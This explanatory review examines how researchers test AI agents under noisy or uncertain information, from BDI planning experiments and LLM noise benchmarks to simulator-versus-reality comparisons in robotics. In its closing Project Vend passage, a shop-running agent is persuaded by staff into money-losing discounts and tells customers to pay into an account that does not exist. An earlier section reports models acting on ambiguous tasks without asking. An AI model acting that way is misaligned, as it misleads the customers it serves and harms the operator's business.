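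The last two levels test misinformation. The beliefs at 0.7 are like those at 0.3 but reversed. SAU can't detect the reversal, and it achieved 6.46 goals at 0.7, compared with 8.24 at 0.3.

In the noisy runs, SAU learned about the world only from whether its actions worked, so in the changing world it could miss a change until an action failed. With perfect information, it missed none. This may be why, compared with perfect information, SAU achieved 0.46 fewer goals with a mean error of 0 in the changing world but only 0.28 fewer in the static one. SAU also plans as if nothing will change by itself, a limitation that Yao and colleagues acknowledge.

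### Trial and error

One likely reason SAU did so well with useless beliefs is that it could find out the truth by trying things. An action whose preconditions were false didn't run and did no damage to the world, and the agent always noticed the failure. It could then go back and try the other plan.

The trees may have made this easier. In similar trees that Yao and Logan used in 2016, the two plans for a top-level goal required opposite facts, so if one plan couldn't start, the other could. The agent also learned several facts for certain from each successful action, so its beliefs probably improved a lot during a run.

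This explanation is an inference, because the paper reports neither the number of failed attempts nor how the error in the beliefs changed over time. It is also incomplete, because SAU achieved fewer goals with useless beliefs than with true ones, which would not happen if mistakes did no harm. Even a successful action can make another plan impossible, as with the rover's picture, and an agent with wrong beliefs is worse at predicting such conflicts.

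### The comparison with FIFO

SAU's win over FIFO is weaker evidence than it seems. FIFO had true beliefs but didn't look ahead, and SA beat it by 3.42 goals with perfect information. SAU therefore started with a large advantage unrelated to uncertainty. It could also choose another plan after a failure, whereas FIFO moved on to its next intention when it got stuck.

FIFO's score also depends heavily on the trees. In Yao and Logan's 2016 experiment, where every goal had two plans, FIFO achieved all ten goals in a static world, so no scheduler could have done better. In changing worlds, its average fell from 8.92 goals to 3.28 as the rate of change rose from 0.2 to 1.9 facts per step. The 2020 experiment used only one rate of change.

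At a mean error of 0.7, SAU's lead over FIFO is only 0.30 goals in the static world and 0.16 in the changing one. The paper gives no confidence intervals. Every average it reports is a multiple of 0.02, which suggests one run on each of the 50 sets. The leads would then be 15 and 8 extra goals out of 500.

The last two leads, 0.30 in the static world and 0.16 in the changing one, may be due to chance. With 50 paired runs, they exceed two standard errors only if the differences between SAU and FIFO have a standard deviation below about 1.06 in the static world and 0.57 in the changing one. If all goals succeeded or failed independently, the standard deviation would be about 2.2. Using the same trees for both schedulers should reduce it, but it would have to fall by half in the static world and by three-quarters in the changing one.

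The leads at a mean error of 0.5, which are 1.14 and 1.00 goals, are much less likely to be due to chance. Both are more than three standard errors, even without any benefit from pairing. The overall decline in SAU's scores is also far too large to be chance. The study therefore establishes that SAU loses nothing when its beliefs are true, that it achieves fewer goals as its beliefs get worse, and that on these trees it can beat FIFO despite having much worse information.

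Two of the paper's percentages also need careful reading. Yao and colleagues say that SAU was "within 5%" of SA in the changing world at a mean error of 0, but SAU achieved 5.8% fewer goals (7.52 versus 7.98). The claim is correct only if it means percentage points of the maximum score, where the difference is 4.6. They also report that SAU achieved about 70% as many goals at the highest error level as at the level labeled 0, which already contains error. Compared with perfect information, it achieved 67% as many in the static world and 64% as many in the changing one.

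### Runs that would settle the open questions

The study can't show whether SAU's probabilities helped, because SA never ran with the same uncertain beliefs. SA requires each belief to be either true or false, so an experimenter could set each one to whichever is more likely and let SA replan after a failure. If SA then did as well as SAU, searching and retrying would explain SAU's success.

| Added run | What it would show |
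|---|---|
| SA with the doubtful beliefs, rounded to true or false | whether SAU gains anything from probabilities |
| SAU with every starting belief at 0.5 | how much it achieves without any initial information |
| FIFO and round-robin with the doubtful beliefs | how the schedulers compare when they have equal information |
| SAU and SA when each failed action uses up time or a resource | how much SAU depends on cheap mistakes |
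| SAU and FIFO on several hundred more sets | whether SAU's small leads at 0.7 are real |

Recording the agent's average belief error after every step would also help. If the error fell quickly even in runs that started at 0.5, that would support the trial-and-error explanation.

These runs would take little computing time. SAU took about 300 milliseconds to choose its first action, and less for later ones. Achieving ten goals takes 150 successful actions, so a run should last less than a minute unless many attempts fail. If the standard deviation of the differences is 2.2, detecting the static lead of 0.30 goals with 80% probability would take about 400 sets, or roughly five hours of computing. Detecting a lead of 0.16 would take about 1,500. Yao and colleagues put their original trees online, so the first four additions could use the same 50 sets.

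### Follow-up work

Later papers by the same researchers address other questions. In *Intention Progression using Quantitative Summary Information*, Yao, Alechina and colleagues (2021) again used 50 sets of ten trees, but tested a method for reducing the computation needed for the search. It needed up to 64% fewer simulations. They tested neither uncertain beliefs nor a changing world. One of their results is still relevant to the 2020 experiment because it shows that search effort can matter almost as much as starting beliefs. On the deepest trees, reducing the ordinary search from 100 simulations per evaluation to one lowered the average number of goals achieved from 7.5 to 5.6. A comparison of SAU with SA should therefore give both the same search effort.

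Archibald and colleagues, a different group, do study BDI agents with uncertain beliefs. Their software explores every possible run and calculates exact probabilities, so the results have no sampling error. In one example, a robotic submarine has to find a pipe, survey it and send a report. With the best choices, each step has a 90% chance of going well. The probability of "mission success" is 81%, but the probability that the submarine ends up believing it has found the pipe, kept its thruster working and sent the report is 73%. The first figure is higher because the mission counts as complete once the submarine has tried to send the report, even if the report doesn't get through.

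The time to build the model grew exponentially with the size of the task, from seconds to hours in a second example with a drone. The submarine model represents what the submarine believes but not where the pipe actually is, so it can't be used to measure belief error.

A later test penalized mistakes heavily, which the 2020 experiment did not. *Intention Progression with Temporally Extended Goals*, by Yao, Alechina and Logan, simulated a Mars rover with a limited battery on a 21-by-21 grid with ten holes. Falling into a hole or running out of power gave a score of minus infinity. Across 50 runs at each setting, the rover completed every experiment when assigned up to 11, and an average of 14.5 when assigned the maximum of 15. However, its beliefs were simply true or false. If the rover were uncertain where the holes were, it could not learn safely by trial and error, and testing it at different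 levels of belief error would show whether it took the longer way around when it should.

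## Noise tests of language-model agents

Yao and colleagues could choose the error in each of their agent's beliefs because the agent stored every belief as a number. Most language-model agents store their beliefs as text, so experimenters corrupt what the agent reads. They make tools return errors or false information, make users vague or inconsistent, or remove details from the task description.

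In a noise test, experimenters control the noise in an agent's input but not the resulting error in its beliefs. If a search tool returns a wrong date, one agent may accept it while another notices that it contradicts an earlier page. The two agents then hold different beliefs at the same noise level, so a difference in their success rates may not come from how they plan.

### AgentNoiseBench

*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, February 2026), one of the broadest tests of this kind, added noise to existing tests of customer service (τ²-bench), of deliveries, shopping and travel (VitaBench), and of answering questions by search. It tested 24 models, all from 2025 or earlier, four times on each task.

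One noise test uses five types of user noise and five types of tool noise, identified from logs of people using agents. Users may be ambiguous, contradict themselves, add irrelevant details, change the subject or probe the limits of what the agent knows. Tools may fail, return incomplete, false or misleading outputs, or add irrelevant text. A language model generates the noise, which must leave the task solvable.

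Under the benchmark's strictest criterion, a run succeeds only if the final result is correct and every step was valid. This excludes lucky successes, but it also penalizes long runs. If the check wrongly rejects 2% of valid steps, a faultless run of 10 steps passes 82% of the time and one of 30 steps only 55%. Noise can make runs longer, so part of a drop in the success rate under noise could come from the scoring. Reporting the plain success rate as well is safer.

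Noise reduced accuracy by 20.8% on average. This appears to be a relative loss, since average accuracy on the search tasks fell only about seven points, from 0.36 to 0.29. The 20.8% figure also combines two very different effects, as the success rates on τ²-bench show.

| Model | No noise | User noise | Tool noise | Share retained with tool noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max, with thinking | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 64% |
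| GPT-5.2, with thinking | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 75% |
| o3 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 81% |
| Average of all published results | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 66% |

User noise reduced the average model's successes by 11%, while tool noise reduced them by 34%. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because a model can often work out what an unclear user message meant, whereas tool outputs are its only evidence about the state of the world.

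Tool noise also reversed the order of the top two models. Qwen3-Max with thinking, which reasons in writing before it acts, scored 0.87 to GPT-5.2's 0.81 without noise, but 0.56 to GPT-5.2's 0.61 with tool noise. Someone who used the noise-free scores to choose a model for unreliable tools would have chosen the wrong one. Both gaps are more than twice the standard error estimated from the variation between runs, but this estimate doesn't account for the choice of tasks. The noise-free airline scores are all multiples of 1/48, which suggests only 12 airline tasks with four runs each, so a different set of tasks might change the order again.

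Wang and colleagues conclude that thinking models are less robust in most scenarios, but their main results are mixed. Under tool noise, thinking models kept 69% of their average score on τ²-bench, while non-thinking models kept 62%. On VitaBench, thinking models kept 80% and non-thinking models 74%. Thinking models kept less only on the search tasks, with 78% against 82%.

Some detailed results look odd. On the airline tasks, every model has exactly the same score with boundary-probing users as with no noise, which is very unlikely if the scores came from separate runs. On the delivery tasks, several scores rose under user noise, including o3's, which went from 39% to 56% when users added irrelevant details. A model that rewrites a request may accidentally add useful information, so Blackwell's guarantee that scrambling can't help does not apply.

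### Noise tuned to do damage

Wang and colleagues adjusted the noise generator's instructions to lower the performance of a reference agent, such as o3, as much as possible while keeping the tasks solvable. They then used the same instructions for every model. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but the scores don't estimate how often an agent will fail in everyday use.

The average error rate alone can't predict how much noise will hurt an agent, because the effect also depends on how the errors are distributed across runs. Suppose an agent in the two-door task hears three sounds and follows the majority, and one sound in three is wrong on average. If the errors occur at random, the agent succeeds 74% of the time. If someone who wants it to fail puts two wrong sounds in half of the runs and none in the others, it succeeds only 50% of the time. If every run has exactly one wrong sound,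 it always succeeds.

Tuning noise against one agent can also distort comparisons, because the noise may miss other agents' weaknesses. Tuning against o3 should have put it at a disadvantage, but it kept the largest share of its τ²-bench score under tool noise. Tuning against a different model might still have changed the ranking of the other models.

Noise tests can instead copy the faults of real tools. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) takes its mix of faults from 57,240 online discussion threads about public tool servers. In its October 2026 results, faults lowered the average task score of two open models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The larger model did not keep a larger share of its score than the smaller one.

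A realistic mix of faults does not establish a realistic fault rate because, as Pan and colleagues point out, failure counts can be turned into rates only if we also know how much people used the system. Programmers are also more likely to report a fault that persists than one that disappears on a second try. In the resulting mix, 91% of the faults were permanent, meaning they recurred on every matching call once they had started. Iannillo and colleagues therefore call it a stress profile. A permanent fault in the only tool that provides a necessary fact makes the task impossible, so part of the loss was probably unavoidable.

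Their results also show that a completion rate can be misleading. Depending on the setup, agents completed 88–97% of the runs set up to include faults, but completing a run only meant finishing without crashing or running out of time or turns. In 55 of the 450 runs, no fault occurred, in some cases because the agent never called a tool. Excluding those runs raises the average loss from 60% to 67%. Experimenters should therefore record how many faults each run encountered.

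### Short-lived faults and silent errors

Rabanser and colleagues found a much more encouraging result for tool faults. They tested 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026, the newest being GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The models attempted 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 questions from GAIA, which require browsing the web, reading files and running code. The researchers injected faults, changed the format of data such as dates, and reworded the instructions. For each change, they calculated the share of its original accuracy that each model retained, capped at 1.

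Most models scored close to 1 when tools failed or formats changed. Rewording lowered scores more, especially on GAIA, and its effect varied widely between models. Every model had low consistency, often solving a task on one attempt and failing it on another under identical conditions. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that models handle technical failures well but are sensitive to wording.

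One explanation is that few faults reached the agent. The experimenters set the fault rate at 20% of calls, but in their published pseudocode the fault injector retries each failed call up to three times, and the retries succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three fail with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105, so a fault would reach the agent in only 0.2 × 0.105 ≈ 2% of calls. If the program worked this way, the chance of at least one fault reaching the agent in a run of ten calls was 19%, compared with 89% without the retries.

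The cap also hides useful information. An agent that solves 13 of 26 tasks without faults and 15 with them has a ratio of 1.15. Faults are unlikely to have helped, so the ratio is a sign that chance alone can shift the result by 15%. The cap reduces the ratio to 1.00, so readers can't see this variation. Even an uncapped ratio can't show whether the agent solved the same tasks in both conditions, because it compares only the totals.

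Agents may also have scored high because the faults were easy to notice. Timeouts, server errors, rate limits and network errors made up 90% of them, and none of the seven fault types was a plausible but false answer. *AgentCheck* (July 2026) tested five agent setups with both failed tool calls and plausible but false answers. On average, agents passed 8.6 to 10 out of 10 tests when tool calls failed, depending on the type of failure, but only 4.2 to 5.2 when the data were bad.

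Different faults also call for different responses. *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* (2026) recommends retrying when a response is incomplete and checking an independent source when it is inconsistent. An agent that only retries would handle timeouts well but false answers badly.

Plausible errors in tool outputs can mislead an agent even on problems it otherwise solves. In *When Tools Lie* (2026), two of Anthropic's models solved every graded math problem when tool outputs were correct. When the outputs were wrong but plausible, Haiku solved 21 of 29 problems (72%) and Sonnet 22 of 27 (81%). The paper concludes that Haiku is substantially more vulnerable, but the nine-point difference has a 95% margin of error of about 22 points.

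### Results at several levels

AgentNoiseBench tests each model without noise and at one setting of each kind of noise, so its results can't show how much noise it takes for Qwen3-Max to fall behind GPT-5.2. If both success rates fell in a straight line, they would cross a little over halfway to the tested noise setting. But if Qwen3-Max lost most of its successes at low noise, GPT-5.2 would be the better choice in almost any environment with imperfect tools.

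*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (September 2026) corrupted three kinds of tool at more than one level and measured how often agents repeated the false result in their final answers. The average rate fell from 68.0% at the first level to 12.6% at the second for a search tool, but only from 35.5% to 24.5% for a tool that runs code. At the second level, tools returned unrelated answers or large numerical errors, which are presumably easier to spot. A bigger error in the tool output can therefore cause a smaller error in the agent's belief, so experimenters who order noise levels by error size shouldn't expect success to fall steadily.

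Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) compared five kinds of evidence in *Don't Blindly Trust It* and included a no-information baseline, which many such tests lack. They changed only the search results, keeping the agent, prompt and available actions the same. The table gives the June 2026 results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. F1 measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct answer, from 0 to 100.

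| What the search tool returned | F1 |
|---|---|
| Correct evidence | 44.8 |
| Misleading evidence early on, then correct evidence | 39.1 |
| No evidence | 22.3 |
| Wrong evidence on a related topic | 9.5 |
| Paragraphs from the wrong pages | 4.7 |

The agent did worse with persistently wrong evidence than with none. GPT-4o, a stronger model from the same year, scored 65.8 with correct evidence, 52.7 with none and 2.8 with paragraphs from the wrong pages. Without the no-evidence score, the results would show that bad evidence hurts, but not that the agent would have done better without the tool. The agents apparently kept relying on the tool when their own knowledge was more accurate.

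The effect of an error also depends on when it occurs, though this may vary by model. Zhang and colleagues found that corrupting only the first search result caused much of the damage to Qwen2.5-7B but did far less harm to GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues found that most models lost more from noise in the middle of a run than from noise at the start or end. They suggest this is because agents are cautious early on and have few choices left near the end.

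Increasing the noise level should mean adding more of the same noise. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) rewrote task descriptions at three levels. In its January 2026 results, the success rate of Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model, fell from 96.9% with the original wording to 88.1% at the highest level. But the levels also differed in the kind of noise. The middle level replaced words with synonyms, changed date formats and reordered the instructions. The highest level also added distractions, paraphrases and corrections halfway through the task, so the drop might come from just one of these additions. Gupta also defined four levels of tool faults but ran only two, 0 and 0.2.

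*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) comes closer to a proper sweep, with six fault rates from 0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.1. It tests silent wrong answers separately. The fault rate applies to each tool step, so longer runs are more likely to contain a fault. In a five-step task, the chance of at least one fault is 41% at a rate of 0.1, 83% at 0.3 and 97% at 0.5.

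All methods use the same set of random seeds, but the seed for each fault also depends on the method and the fault rate. Two methods may therefore encounter different faults on the same task, and a fault that occurs when the rate is 0.1 may be absent when it is 0.2. Reusing the same random numbers for every method and rate would avoid this weakness in the design.

### Missing information in the task

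Removing a detail from the task description makes an agent less certain without giving it false information. The agent may be able to recover the detail by asking, so these tests also measure whether it asks when it needs to.

*LHAW* (February 2026) removes information from long office, programming and tool-use tasks. Some missing details hardly matter, so the paper runs agents on the incomplete versions and sorts the versions by the results. For the programming and tool-use tasks, it selects 31 versions where the missing information was critical to the outcome, 34 where outcomes diverged and 35 where the loss was harmless. An agent that asks about everything would look good on the critical versions, but the harmless ones would show that it wastes people's time.

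The sorting needs care because agents are inconsistent. LHAW kept programming and tool-use tasks that every reference model had solved at least once in three attempts. A model that solves a task a third of the time has about a 70% chance of meeting that requirement, and about a 30% chance of then failing three new attempts even if nothing is missing. The experimenter should therefore run the complete and incomplete versions equally often and compare their success rates.

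A test that counts only whether agents reach the goal can favor agents that guess. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (October 2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks, and they reached the goal 89.2% of the time. On the ambiguous tasks, however, 38.8% of runs broke the benchmark's rule on ambiguity, often because the model acted when it should have asked. Gemini 3 Flash reached the goal in 95.5% of all tasks, compared with 85.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it broke the rule on 40% of the ambiguous tasks, twice as often as Gemini 3.1 Pro.

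### Agents that write out their beliefs

If an agent writes its beliefs down separately, the experimenter can once again corrupt them directly. BeliefAct records beliefs as probabilities, while *Agent-BRACE* (May 2026) uses words. It splits the belief into short statements about the world, such as where the agent is or what it is carrying. Each statement has one of seven labels: confirmed, almost certain, probable, possible, unlikely, doubtful or unknown.

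An experimenter could change a statement's label from "confirmed" to "possible" and see whether the agent checks the statement before it acts. As with corrupted probabilities, the part of the agent that chooses actions must not see the original observations. The experimenter could also test calibration by counting how many of the statements labeled "probable" are true.

The labels don't form a single scale of uncertainty, however, so moving a label down the list can make the agent either more or less certain. *Agent-BRACE* ranks "unknown" below "doubtful", but an agent that calls a statement doubtful is fairly sure that it is false, while one that calls it unknown has no idea. "Doubtful" might mean a 0.1 probability that the statement is true, and "unknown" 0.5. Before using the labels in a noise sweep, the experimenter should measure how often statements with each label are true, and treat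 "unknown" separately.

### Training with noise

Agents may learn to cope with noise if they encounter it in training. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Noise*, trained two Qwen3 models by reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for success. Their method, NoisyAgent, begins with clean tasks and adds noise to at most half of the practice runs. It makes a type of noise more frequent and severe once the model's success rates with and without it differ by less than five percentage points.

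The models were tested on AgentNoiseBench in May 2026. The table shows success rates under noise, averaged over six kinds of task, including retail and travel. "Ordinary training" means the same learning method without noise.

| Model | Before training | After ordinary training | After training with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.9% | 22.1% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.5% | 27.5% | 32.1% |

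Training with noise beat ordinary training on all six kinds of task for both models, but ordinary training accounts for more than half of the total improvement. Comparing noise training only with the untrained model would therefore overstate the effect of the noise.

Chen and colleagues also report gains on benchmarks without noise. If the clean and noisy scores rise in proportion, the agent has become better at the tasks but still loses the same share of its successes under noise. To show greater robustness, experimenters need to compare that share before and after training.

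These results don't establish that the gains carry over to unfamiliar noise. All seven types of noise used in training also appear in AgentNoiseBench, which adds only changes of subject and boundary-probing questions to the user noise. The scores combine familiar and unfamiliar types, so the improvement could come entirely from the familiar ones. A stronger test would leave one type out of training, such as misleading tool outputs, and measure performance on that type alone. Repeating this for each type would show which skills transfer, since an agent that has learned to retry after a failed call may still believe a false answer from a tool.

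## From simulated results to claims about the real world

An agent trained on seven kinds of noise may fail on an eighth. A noise sweep likewise tests only the kinds of error that the simulator includes. In the early 1990s, planning researchers argued about whether such results apply outside the simulator, and since 2020 roboticists have tested this by running the same agents in simulators and on real robots.

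### The debate over test beds

In 1993, Steve Hanks, Martha Pollack and Paul Cohen published an article in *AI Magazine* (vol. 14, no. 4) on test beds, the simulated worlds in which researchers compare agents. Pollack had helped create Tileworld, and Cohen had worked on Phoenix, a simulation of forest fires in Yellowstone National Park. All three agreed that experiments were useful, but they disagreed about what researchers could establish using small artificial worlds.

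The argument for test beds is that they can reveal causes. In a position paper in *Collected Notes from The Benchmarks and Metrics Workshop* (Drummond, Kaelbling and Rosenschein, 1991), Pat Langley argues that real problems matter in practice but give little help in working out why one agent beats another. In an artificial world, the experimenter can change one thing at a time. *Introducing the Tileworld* describes a simulated robot and environment, both with many adjustable settings, and Pollack proposes in workshop slides using them to find out which agent designs suit which conditions. Such a finding might hold elsewhere even if the scores don't. In *Testing Heuristics*, Hooker (1995) similarly argues against competitions between algorithms because they show which one is faster but not why.

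Simulators also reveal the true state and allow far more runs. By June 1990, the Phoenix group had analyzed over 2,000 simulated firefighting episodes.

*Ecological Validity* (Cohen, 1995) quotes Hanks at length on two studies of Tileworld agents. Hanks argued that the agents' planning method worked only because their world was so simple. The agent had at most four basic actions, didn't have to consider indirect effects, and had "complete, perfect, and cost-free information about the world". Anyone who wants to generalize from such a study therefore has to argue that the aspect it examined can be separated from everything it left out. This objection is especially serious for research on uncertain beliefs, because an agent with complete and perfect information never has to decide whether another observation is worth making.

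Rodney Brooks, who built mobile robots, criticized simulations more bluntly at the 1990 workshop. On one slide he called them "doomed to succeed", a phrase he credited to David Miller, who got it from Takeo Kanade. He also warned that simulations usually make researchers concentrate on the wrong problems.

Cohen agreed that the danger was real but thought it could be avoided. Psychologists had faced the same complaint about experiments that flash an image for a fraction of a second, which hardly resembles ordinary seeing. Cohen advised starting from a question that other researchers also want to answer. This helps prevent pointless experiments, but it doesn't show that any particular result will carry over to the real world.

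Bryson and colleagues replied to the claim that only robots provide trustworthy evidence. Laboratory robots have crude sensors and few competing goals, so a robot may face an easier problem than an agent in a good simulator. When a whole community shares a simulator, it is also harder for one group to adjust it to favor a particular theory, and other laboratories can repeat the runs exactly. They mention the Khepera, a small robot so simple that its results were nearly identical to those of its simulator, and point out that this match either supports using the simulator or counts against using the robot.

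Neither reply removes Hanks's demand for an argument that results from the simple world apply to the complicated one. But that argument rests on a factual claim, which researchers can check by running the same agents in both worlds.

### What a simulator fixes by assumption

A sweep varies one or two settings and holds the rest of the simulated world fixed. Some of the fixed features reflect assumptions about error that may matter more than the noise level.

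| What the simulator fixes | A typical assumption | What may happen outside |
|---|---|---|
| The kinds of error | a sensor sometimes gives the wrong reading | the robot is on the wrong floor and every reading is correct |
| Whether errors are independent | each reading fails separately | low sun spoils every camera image for an hour |
| How failures reveal themselves | a failed action reports that it failed | a parcel slides off the robot unnoticed |
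| What mistakes cost | a failed attempt uses up one step | a failed grasp breaks the cup |
| Which surprises can occur | objects appear and disappear at a set rate | a fire drill fills the corridor with people |

Trial and error was a good strategy in the experiment by Yao and colleagues because failures were always visible and did no damage. In a building where parcels slide off unnoticed, the agent would record false beliefs with complete certainty.

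Designers of a simulation can easily make its sources of uncertainty independent by accident. Hexmoor and DeSiano (1999), in *Autonomy control software*, summarize work by James Gunderson and Worthy Martin, who represented sensor uncertainty, outside events and operator uncertainty as three separate probabilities. In their simulations, each was directly and independently related to whether the agent carried out its plan. In a real system, one cause may affect all three. Fog, for example, can blind the sensors, delay other vehicles and confuse the operator at the same time, which three separate probabilities can't represent.

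Simulated noise can also make a task too hard. In a paper for the 1990 workshop, David Chapman argued that real uncertainty comes mostly from ignorance, not from true randomness, and that real noise has patterns which sensible agents exploit. Simulators usually spread errors evenly, which leaves an agent no pattern to exploit. Suppose that in the two-door task, a nearby machine runs 30% of the time. The sounds are no better than coin flips while it runs and always correct otherwise, so their average accuracy is 85%. An agent that can hear the machine waits for it to stop, listens once and always finds the prize. If the errors are spread evenly at the same 85% accuracy, an agent needs an average of 2.7 sounds to succeed 97% of the time.

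### Why stronger noise can't replace a missing kind of error

Experimenters sometimes increase the noise in a simulator, hoping to make up for what they left out. They expect an agent that copes with 30% wrong sounds in the simulator to cope with 15% wrong sounds plus whatever else the real world contains.

Comparing two agents shows why this fails. Both wait to act until they have heard two more sounds from one side than from the other, but the roaming agent moves to a different spot before each sound while the stationary agent stays put. Position makes no difference in the simulator, so their success rates are identical at every noise level. The real room has an echo that makes every sound heard from one spot seem to come from the same side as the first. At an accuracy of 0.85, the stationary agent succeeds only 85% of the time in this room, while the roaming agent succeeds 97% of the time.

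Lowering the simulator's accuracy to about 0.70 would reproduce the stationary agent's 85%, but only by coincidence, because the sweep varies only accuracy and does not model the echo. The simulator would then wrongly predict 85% for the roaming agent too. It would also predict that the stationary agent listens 3.4 times on average, when with the echo it always listens exactly twice.

Extra noise can still provide a margin of safety if the error missing from the simulation resembles the simulated error. The experimenter has to argue for that resemblance separately, because a high score at 30% noise is not evidence of it.

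In a well-known robotics case, a simulator misrepresented the consequences of mistakes. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, studied robots that had to drive to a given point indoors. They scanned a laboratory to make a virtual copy, then ran nine navigation programs in both the copy and the real room. Across the nine programs, simulated and real success rates had a correlation of only 0.18. The main reason was that simulated robots slid along walls they hit, whereas real robots stop, and the programs had learned to use the sliding as a shortcut.

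Kadian and colleagues raised the correlation to 0.84 by changing the simulator's settings. They already had the real results when they compared settings, so the higher correlation shows that a better simulator was possible, but it is weaker evidence that this simulator would have predicted how a tenth program performed.

### Ranking, success rate and decline

A simulator may be used to predict which agent is best, how often an agent will succeed, or how quickly its success rate falls as noise increases. A simulator that predicts one of these accurately may not predict the others, and the usual measures of agreement between simulated and real results mainly assess how well it ranks agents.

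The Pearson correlation r, which Kadian and colleagues used, is 1 whenever the real scores lie on a rising straight line when plotted against the simulated ones. If every simulated score is exactly a third of the real one, r is still 1. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024), which introduced a set of simulated robot tasks called SIMPLER, added a measure of ranking mistakes. For each agent i, it finds the most serious mistake in ranking that agent against another, measured by the real difference between the two, and averages the results over all M agents:

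MMRV = (1/M) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| × [1 if the simulator orders i and j wrongly, otherwise 0].

Here R is a real success rate. If three agents have real success rates of 60%, 48% and 32% and the simulator swaps the top two, the mistakes are 12, 12 and 0 points, and the average is 8. Swapping two agents with nearly equal real success rates therefore adds little to MMRV. MMRV does not measure how far the simulated success rates are from the real ones.

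*SimFoundry* (2026) shows how large that difference can be. It builds simulated copies of real scenes and compares learned robot control programs, including π0 and π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence and GR00T N1.6 from Nvidia. The table gives the success rates on two tasks.

| Task | Program | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack dishware | π0 | 100% | 34% |
| | π0.5 | 100% | 64% |
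| | GR00T N1.6 | 40% | 0% |
| Store a marker | π0 | 48% | 4% |
| | π0.5 | 60% | 20% |
| | GR00T N1.6 | 32% | 0% |

The correlations between simulated and real results are 0.88 and 0.92, and MMRV is 0 on both tasks. But π0 stacked the dishes in every real trial and in only a third of the simulated ones, so someone who relied on the simulated success rate would have wrongly rejected it.

A simulated failure can be as misleading as a simulated success, even if the simulator seems easier than the real world. GR00T N1.6 failed every simulated run of both tasks but succeeded in 40% of the real runs with the dishes and 32% of those with the marker.

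Correlations based on three programs are also weak evidence. If real and simulated scores were unrelated and normally distributed, a correlation of 0.88 or higher would occur about 16% of the time.

Neither r nor MMRV, as researchers usually calculate them, measures how much success declines as noise increases, which is what a sweep measures. Calculating r across noise levels instead of across agents doesn't help, because almost any two falling curves are highly correlated. Suppose that, as noise increases, success falls from 90% to 85, 80, 75 and 70% in the simulator, and from 60% to 58, 50, 35 and 15% in reality. The correlation is 0.95, although the agent keeps 78% of its initial success rate in the simulator and only 25% in reality. The experimenter should compare these retained shares, or the two curves themselves, which requires real trials at more than one noise level.

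Low simulated scores make such a comparison harder. With the marker, π0 succeeded in 4% of simulated runs without noise, so adding noise could lower its score by at most 4 percentage points. Its curve would look flat even if noise badly affected the real robot.

### Recent paired tests in robotics

*PolaRiS* (2025) compared real and simulated performance in six pairs of environments at two institutions. The robot was a single arm with two cameras, one on its wrist. Each control program made 20 real attempts in each environment. *PolaRiS* reports that its simulated results correlated strongly with the real ones, even in environments its simulator had not covered before, and matched them better than results from existing simulators did.

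*SimFoundry* later compared its simulator with *PolaRiS* and found that success rates in its own were much closer to the real ones. Most programs did poorly in *PolaRiS*, especially on tasks where they had extra training on real data. So each project has reported that its own simulator agrees best with reality. A comparison by a third group, on tasks that neither project chose, would be more convincing.

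Having only twenty real attempts per program also limits what a paired test can show. At a success rate near 50%, the standard error is 11 points. If one program's true success rate is 60% and another's is 50%, the worse one will come out ahead in about one comparison in five, and an accurate simulator will appear to have ranked them wrongly. Sampling error in the real trials also lowers the correlation between simulated and real success rates. If the true success rates of a group of programs have a standard deviation of 15 points, even a perfect simulator would typically show a correlation of only about 0.8 in a single environment. A low correlation may therefore result from too few real trials rather than a bad simulator.

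Some researchers have replaced hand-built simulators with learned world models, neural networks that generate the video a robot's cameras would record after each action. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) compared the predictions of one such model with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a control program on five tasks. The model predicted which versions were better and which changes to the scene hurt performance most. Predicting the effects of such changes is closer to what a noise sweep requires than ranking versions under one set of conditions. But a network trained on recordings presumably predicts accidents poorly when they are rare in those recordings, so it may leave out the errors that matter most.

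In all these comparisons, the real-world tests took place in a laboratory, usually one that the researchers had copied to make the simulator, so the Khepera problem remains. A high correlation shows that the simulator matches the laboratory, but a robot in someone's kitchen may meet children, pets and wet floors that are in neither.

### Language-model agents and simulated people

There are fewer paired tests of this kind for language-model agents, and one of the closest involves vending machines. In Vending-Bench, which Andon Labs published in February 2025, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for months of simulated time, ordering stock and setting prices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best models then available, finished with an average of about $2,200 in cash and goods, although it failed badly in some runs. The person who tried the same task finished with $844.

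A few months later, Anthropic and Andon Labs had a newer model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. In this trial, called Project Vend, the shop lost money. Staff talked the agent into discounts and free items, and it bought metal cubes at their request and sold them below cost. It also told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. In the simulator, a formula set demand based on factors such as price and season, so customers couldn't haggle. Making simulated sales more random would not have tested whether the agent could refuse a discount.

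This single real run, with a different model and different tools, can't give a correlation, but it does show what kind of thing the simulator had fixed by assumption. In a second phase, with newer models and better tools, the shop did better business, but staff could still persuade the agent to make bad decisions.

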